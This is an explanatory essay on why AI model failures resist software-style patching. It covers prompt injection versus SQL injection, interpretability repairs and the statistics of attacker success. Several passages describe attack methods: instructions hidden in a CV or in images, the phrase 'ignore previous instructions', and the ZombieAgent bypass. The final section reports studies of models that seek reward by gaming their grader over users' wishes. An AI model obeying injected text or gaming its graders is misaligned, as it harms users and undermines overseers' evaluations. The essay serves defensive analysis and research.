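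In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the closely related comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. David C worries that people who have spent years securing websites will expect the fixes they know to work on language models.

### Narrow repairs, old tests and cheap variants

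Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the team put the instructions in a picture. Like the theatre's voucher page, the picture input was a second way in that lacked the check.

Unlike a software patch, safety training sometimes also works on variants it didn't cover. Microsoft used only English in the later training of its Phi-3.5 models, including the safety training. The models' refusals, and their resistance to prompts designed to get round them, still carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A programmer who fixes one of four copies of a faulty function knows that the other three still have the bug, whereas a model's developer has to test the other variants to find out whether the training fixed them too.

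The old test is also weaker evidence for a model than for a program. Most programs give the same result for the same input every time, so running the test once after the patch shows whether the patch works on that input. A model's output is usually partly random. To look for bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team sent it each prompt, such as one about a secretary and a boss, 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that even after a prompt has produced something harmful, the team may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work for the same reason. People can also disagree about whether the output was harmful. The old test is still worth keeping, since a model that fails it has not been repaired.

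Variants of a prompt take almost no effort to make. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT can generate many versions of a prompt, convert them into various encodings, send them to a model and score the answers. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of web pages that evaded a phishing detector, in which attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

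Developers can use the same tools before release. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models in break-fix cycles, in which one group attacks the model and another repairs it, repeatedly, until a wide range of attacks fails. This is the best reply to the claim that easily made variants favour attackers, and a good reason to run such cycles. But a tool that rewrites known prompts mostly finds close variants of them. ZombieAgent got past ChatGPT's link rule with a new idea that rewording the first attack would probably not have produced.

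### Looking for the cause inside a model

When V8's engineers fixed the infinite loop counter, they could find the faulty calculation and state which starting values and step sizes were safe. An AI model has billions of weights, and its developer has no equivalent line of code to correct. *Interpretability* research tries to fill this gap by working out how the computations inside a model produce its outputs. According to the *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, researchers can now find neurons that store particular facts and edit single facts in a model's memory, but it describes the tools for fixing a fault without retraining as limited.

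OpenAI has come closest to finding something like a root cause, in models with emergent misalignment. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the numbers inside a model into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the feature whose activity had fallen most in the misaligned models, which seemed to represent the role of a helpful assistant. When the researchers turned it back up, every misaligned model gave bad answers less than 1% of the time, and its answers still made sense.

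That repair is impressive, but the researchers could compare each model before and after the training that caused the fault, which most developers can't do. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the first step was to pick out the features that differed most between the two versions. If a fault dates from a model's original training, there may be no version without it to use for comparison.

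In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent care. The models missed more than half of the urgent cases. The researchers then adjusted numbers inside each model while it ran to see whether it would catch the cases it had missed.

| What the researchers adjusted | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
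|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts linked to the danger | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Medical concepts chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activity in one layer, shifted towards that of correct answers | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| A similar shift in another layer, ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did more good than harm, and it left three-quarters of the missed cases uncorrected. Using the concepts linked to danger worked no better than using random ones, so the 17 corrections are weak evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

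The model did seem to contain information about which cases were urgent. Basu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to recognise them. Given one urgent and one harmless case, the probe scored the urgent one higher 98.2% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much information about urgency the model contained. A doctor had invented 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real messages would score about 83% on the same measure.

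The study also used models with seven or eight billion weights, and the researchers trained their autoencoder on just these 400 cases, so its complete failure is weak evidence about larger efforts. A probe could be useful even if nobody can correct the model. For example, a clinic could have a nurse read every message the probe flags.

A feature can also apply more narrowly than it appears to. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a case from 2024 in which researchers studied a model's chats and found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. A developer who repaired the model through that feature would have made a narrow patch without knowing it.

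Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a simple explanation of a model leaves out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a more optimistic essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who audited the model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main job, while 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds for other models, tracing a fault may be much easier than most researchers have assumed, though Africa calls the most hopeful version of this view highly speculative.

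Even a complete list of a model's neurons and what each one does would not be enough for a repair like FreeType's. FreeType's developers could check that no picture wider than 32,767 pixels gets past a certain line of code, whatever else the file contains. For a comparable repair, interpretability researchers would need a condition that rules out the harmful behaviour for every possible input, and a way to prove that the model always meets it.

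### Side effects, good and bad

Further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a very simple learner, a table of probabilities for different actions. The researchers rewarded good actions and ignored a second trait. The trait became more common when they had arranged for it to occur more often in good actions than in bad ones, and less common when they had arranged the reverse. If no action had the trait, training could not make it appear.

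The same thing could happen to the theatre's chatbot. Suppose it writes ten replies to a false refund claim. Five refuse and earn a reward, and four of those are curt. The other five pay, earn nothing, and include one curt reply. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the change in a trait's average, in its simplest form, as

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for a curt reply and 0 for a polite one, *w* is the reward, and *w̄* is the average reward. Dividing the covariance, 0.15, by the average reward, 0.5, gives a change of 0.3. If the chatbot copied only its rewarded replies, the share of curt ones would rise from 50% to 80%, although tone played no part in the grading. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

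Code patches have side effects too, as Chrome's second patch and the changes to WebKit did. But a programmer can look up which functions use the changed code, while a model uses its weights for every answer. The theatre could test for curtness if it thought to, but it can't get a list of everything else that might have changed.

This spread is also the strongest argument for training over patching, because it lets training repair failures that nobody listed. OpenAI's training on good conduct improved the model's results on health tests that used doctors' marking criteria, even when Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all the health and science conversations from the training data. It also became harder to get bad health advice from the model by asking it to play a harmful character, while requests for more helpful advice worked as well as before.

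Ordinary patches very rarely do anything like this. MiraclePtr protects Chrome from bugs that nobody has found, but only from one kind of bug, which its designers chose in advance.

The effect may depend heavily on the model and the data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their artificial conversations weren't good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out more generally that researchers have no principled way to predict from an agent's training how it will behave in a new environment. A developer can therefore test whether a repair has spread, but can't yet predict how far it will spread.

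### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. Suppose the theatre's website looks up a customer by pasting the name they type into an SQL command. An attacker can then type a name that ends with another command, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, and attackers have used it to copy or change whole databases for nearly 30 years.

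Programmers can properly fix SQL injection with a *parameterised query*. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the customer's name separately. The database treats whatever goes in the gap as data, not as an instruction, so programmers don't have to guess what an attacker might type.

Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. In David C's example, a company asks a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. The obvious remedy would be to send the CV separately, as data.

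A language model has no equivalent of the gap. It receives the company's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text) and predicts which token comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to prioritize the company's instructions. David C says these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They can make an attack less likely to work, but the model may still follow instructions in the CV.

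David C is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always find another way to say the same thing. Blocking a phrase is like the hurried programmer's rule that rejects only −1, except that it leaves an attacker far more alternatives to try.

Two years earlier, the NCSC had taken a different view, suggesting that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C thinks the history of SQL injection is still a useful warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into most websites without protecting them, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most applications in the same way, but there may be no equivalent of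 the parameterised query to prevent prompt injection.

This is a serious problem for Microsoft's comparison with buffer overflows. David C counts buffer overflows among the bugs that developers can tackle by separating instructions from data, for example with processors that label each piece of memory by its purpose. If much of the progress against buffer overflows came from defences that enforce this separation, that progress is weak evidence that prompt injections will decline without such defences.

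But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim that models will learn to keep the two apart. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text might produce any output and reveal any private information it has received. They hope enough layers of defence will make attacks cost more than they earn. David C also wants to reduce the likelihood and damage of attacks, so the recommendations are much the same, but the two accounts differ on how much risk will remain once developers follow them. OpenAI's two rules about links are a small piece of evidence for David C's view, since the first worked only until someone thought of a different way to leak the same data.

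### Limiting what the model can reach

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In software security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. Splwow64 was in a similar position, and Microsoft's last patch worked by confining every copy to the message's own buffer, whatever the sender requested. The equivalent for a language model is ordinary code that limits the model's actions even when it has been fooled.

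A simple version of this comes from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. When a customer writes to the theatre's chatbot, the chatbot should be able to look up that customer's orders and nobody else's, and it should not be able to approve a refund, because the customer can't approve one. The false story about the manager then won't get a refund approved, and neither will any other story in any language.

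Restricting a model's access in this way can remove the reason for having it. If ChatGPT's Deep Research agent lost access to private messages and the web whenever it read an email from a stranger, it would be much safer but much less useful. David C accepts that some systems can't tolerate the remaining risk and says language models may be the wrong tool for them.

Limits also don't prevent harm that the answer itself causes. The models in the study by Basu and colleagues had no tools to misuse, but if a clinic relied on one and it told a patient with an emergency to wait, the patient could die. Training and human checks have to prevent this kind of harm.

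The comparison with software holds without adjustment when the fault is in the code around the model. Microsoft's team found that an AI service for processing videos used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a file that made the service send requests to Microsoft's internal systems. The developers fixed the known bug by updating FFmpeg. They also moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment with no network access, which limits the damage another such bug could cause.

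### How many failures are left

Suppose an AI system fails in 1 of every 10,000 uses, with nobody trying to make it fail. Over ten million uses, it would fail about 1,000 times. A repair that removes 99% of those failures would leave about ten.

This calculation suits a rare failure with no attacker, because ordinary users aren't looking for the failure and the failures add up with use. Ten mistaken £20 refunds are not worth another round of repair. If one failure would be a catastrophe, the expected number matters less than the chance of having none, which is about 1 in 22,000 when ten are expected. To reduce the chance of any failure in ten million uses to 1%, the developers would need a failure rate of about one in a billion. The repair would have to remove 99.999% of the original failures, and confirming that by tests alone would take about three billion tests without a failure.

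An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A clean run of 3,000 tests bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence, so it still allows a rate at which an attacker with 3,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To hold that attacker to a 5% chance, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000, which takes roughly 175,000 clean tests to establish. The ratio is about the same at any scale, with some 58 clean tests needed for each attempt the attacker can make.

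A success rate of 0.001 can also arise in two ways. Every prompt may work by chance one time in a thousand, so the attacker needs about 1,000 new attempts for each further success. Or one prompt in a thousand may work every time, and an attacker who finds it can reuse or sell it, because it is as reliable as a software exploit. Random tests give the developer the same average in both cases, but repeating each test prompt many times would distinguish them.

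Bullwinkel and colleagues also stress the cost of each attempt. They cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Developers can therefore aim to make that prompt too expensive to find. If each attempt on the theatre's chatbot costs an attacker 1p and succeeds one time in a thousand, a £20 refund costs about £10 to steal. A repair that cuts the success rate to one in ten thousand raises that to £100, more than the refund is worth. The flaw is still there, however, and the repair would not protect a prize worth millions.

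Monitoring makes attacks even harder. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool can give an early warning. If the theatre blocks an account after 20 failures, an attacker with a success rate of 0.001 per attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding with each account and needs 150 accounts to make 3,000 attempts. This defence fails if the attacker can practise elsewhere, such as on their own copy of the same model.

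Attackers also deliberately look for cases unlike the tests, where none of these bounds apply, and ordinary users can encounter such cases too. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only after release, and describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find them from users' responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. A developer who measures only resistance to attack could miss failures in ordinary use, which are more common.

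### Whether varied training has a cost

Narrow repairs often fail, so developers have good reason to train a model on as many kinds of failure as they can. But this variety might also make the model more likely to seek reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

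A reward-seeking model habitually works out what will earn a high score, then does that. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to show why training on a variety of tasks might encourage this. Suppose a model can do well at each task either by learning the task or by reasoning about the grader. Skill at checking refund claims may not help it much with writing code, but reasoning about the grader can help with both. Each new kind of task therefore gives the model more practice at reasoning about the grader. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still take over if there are enough kinds of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument, that training reinforces a widely useful way of thinking in more situations.

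The toy result holds only if reasoning about the grader improves the score on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post's author calls several of the simplifications unrealistic, including the assumption that learning the ordinary skills for a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. A commenter objected that if a model needs those skills anyway, also thinking about the grader may be wasted effort. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking. Honesty might spread for the same reason, which would fit OpenAI's results with varied conversations.

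If the prediction is right, held-out variants could miss the problem entirely. A chatbot that refuses false refund claims because a grader would approve of the refusal will also refuse new ones, as long as it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game-playing agent that learned to run right because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end. The agent appeared to have learned to collect the coin, and the difference showed only when someone moved the coin.

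To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's model o3 that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce the effect strongly enough for this test to detect.

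Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training, so the evidence that variety does harm comes mainly from theory. That evidence gives little reason to return to training on near-copies, which has already failed in practice. It gives more reason to run Højmark and colleagues' test on a model before and after a broad repair, because good answers on new variants can't show whose approval the model was seeking.
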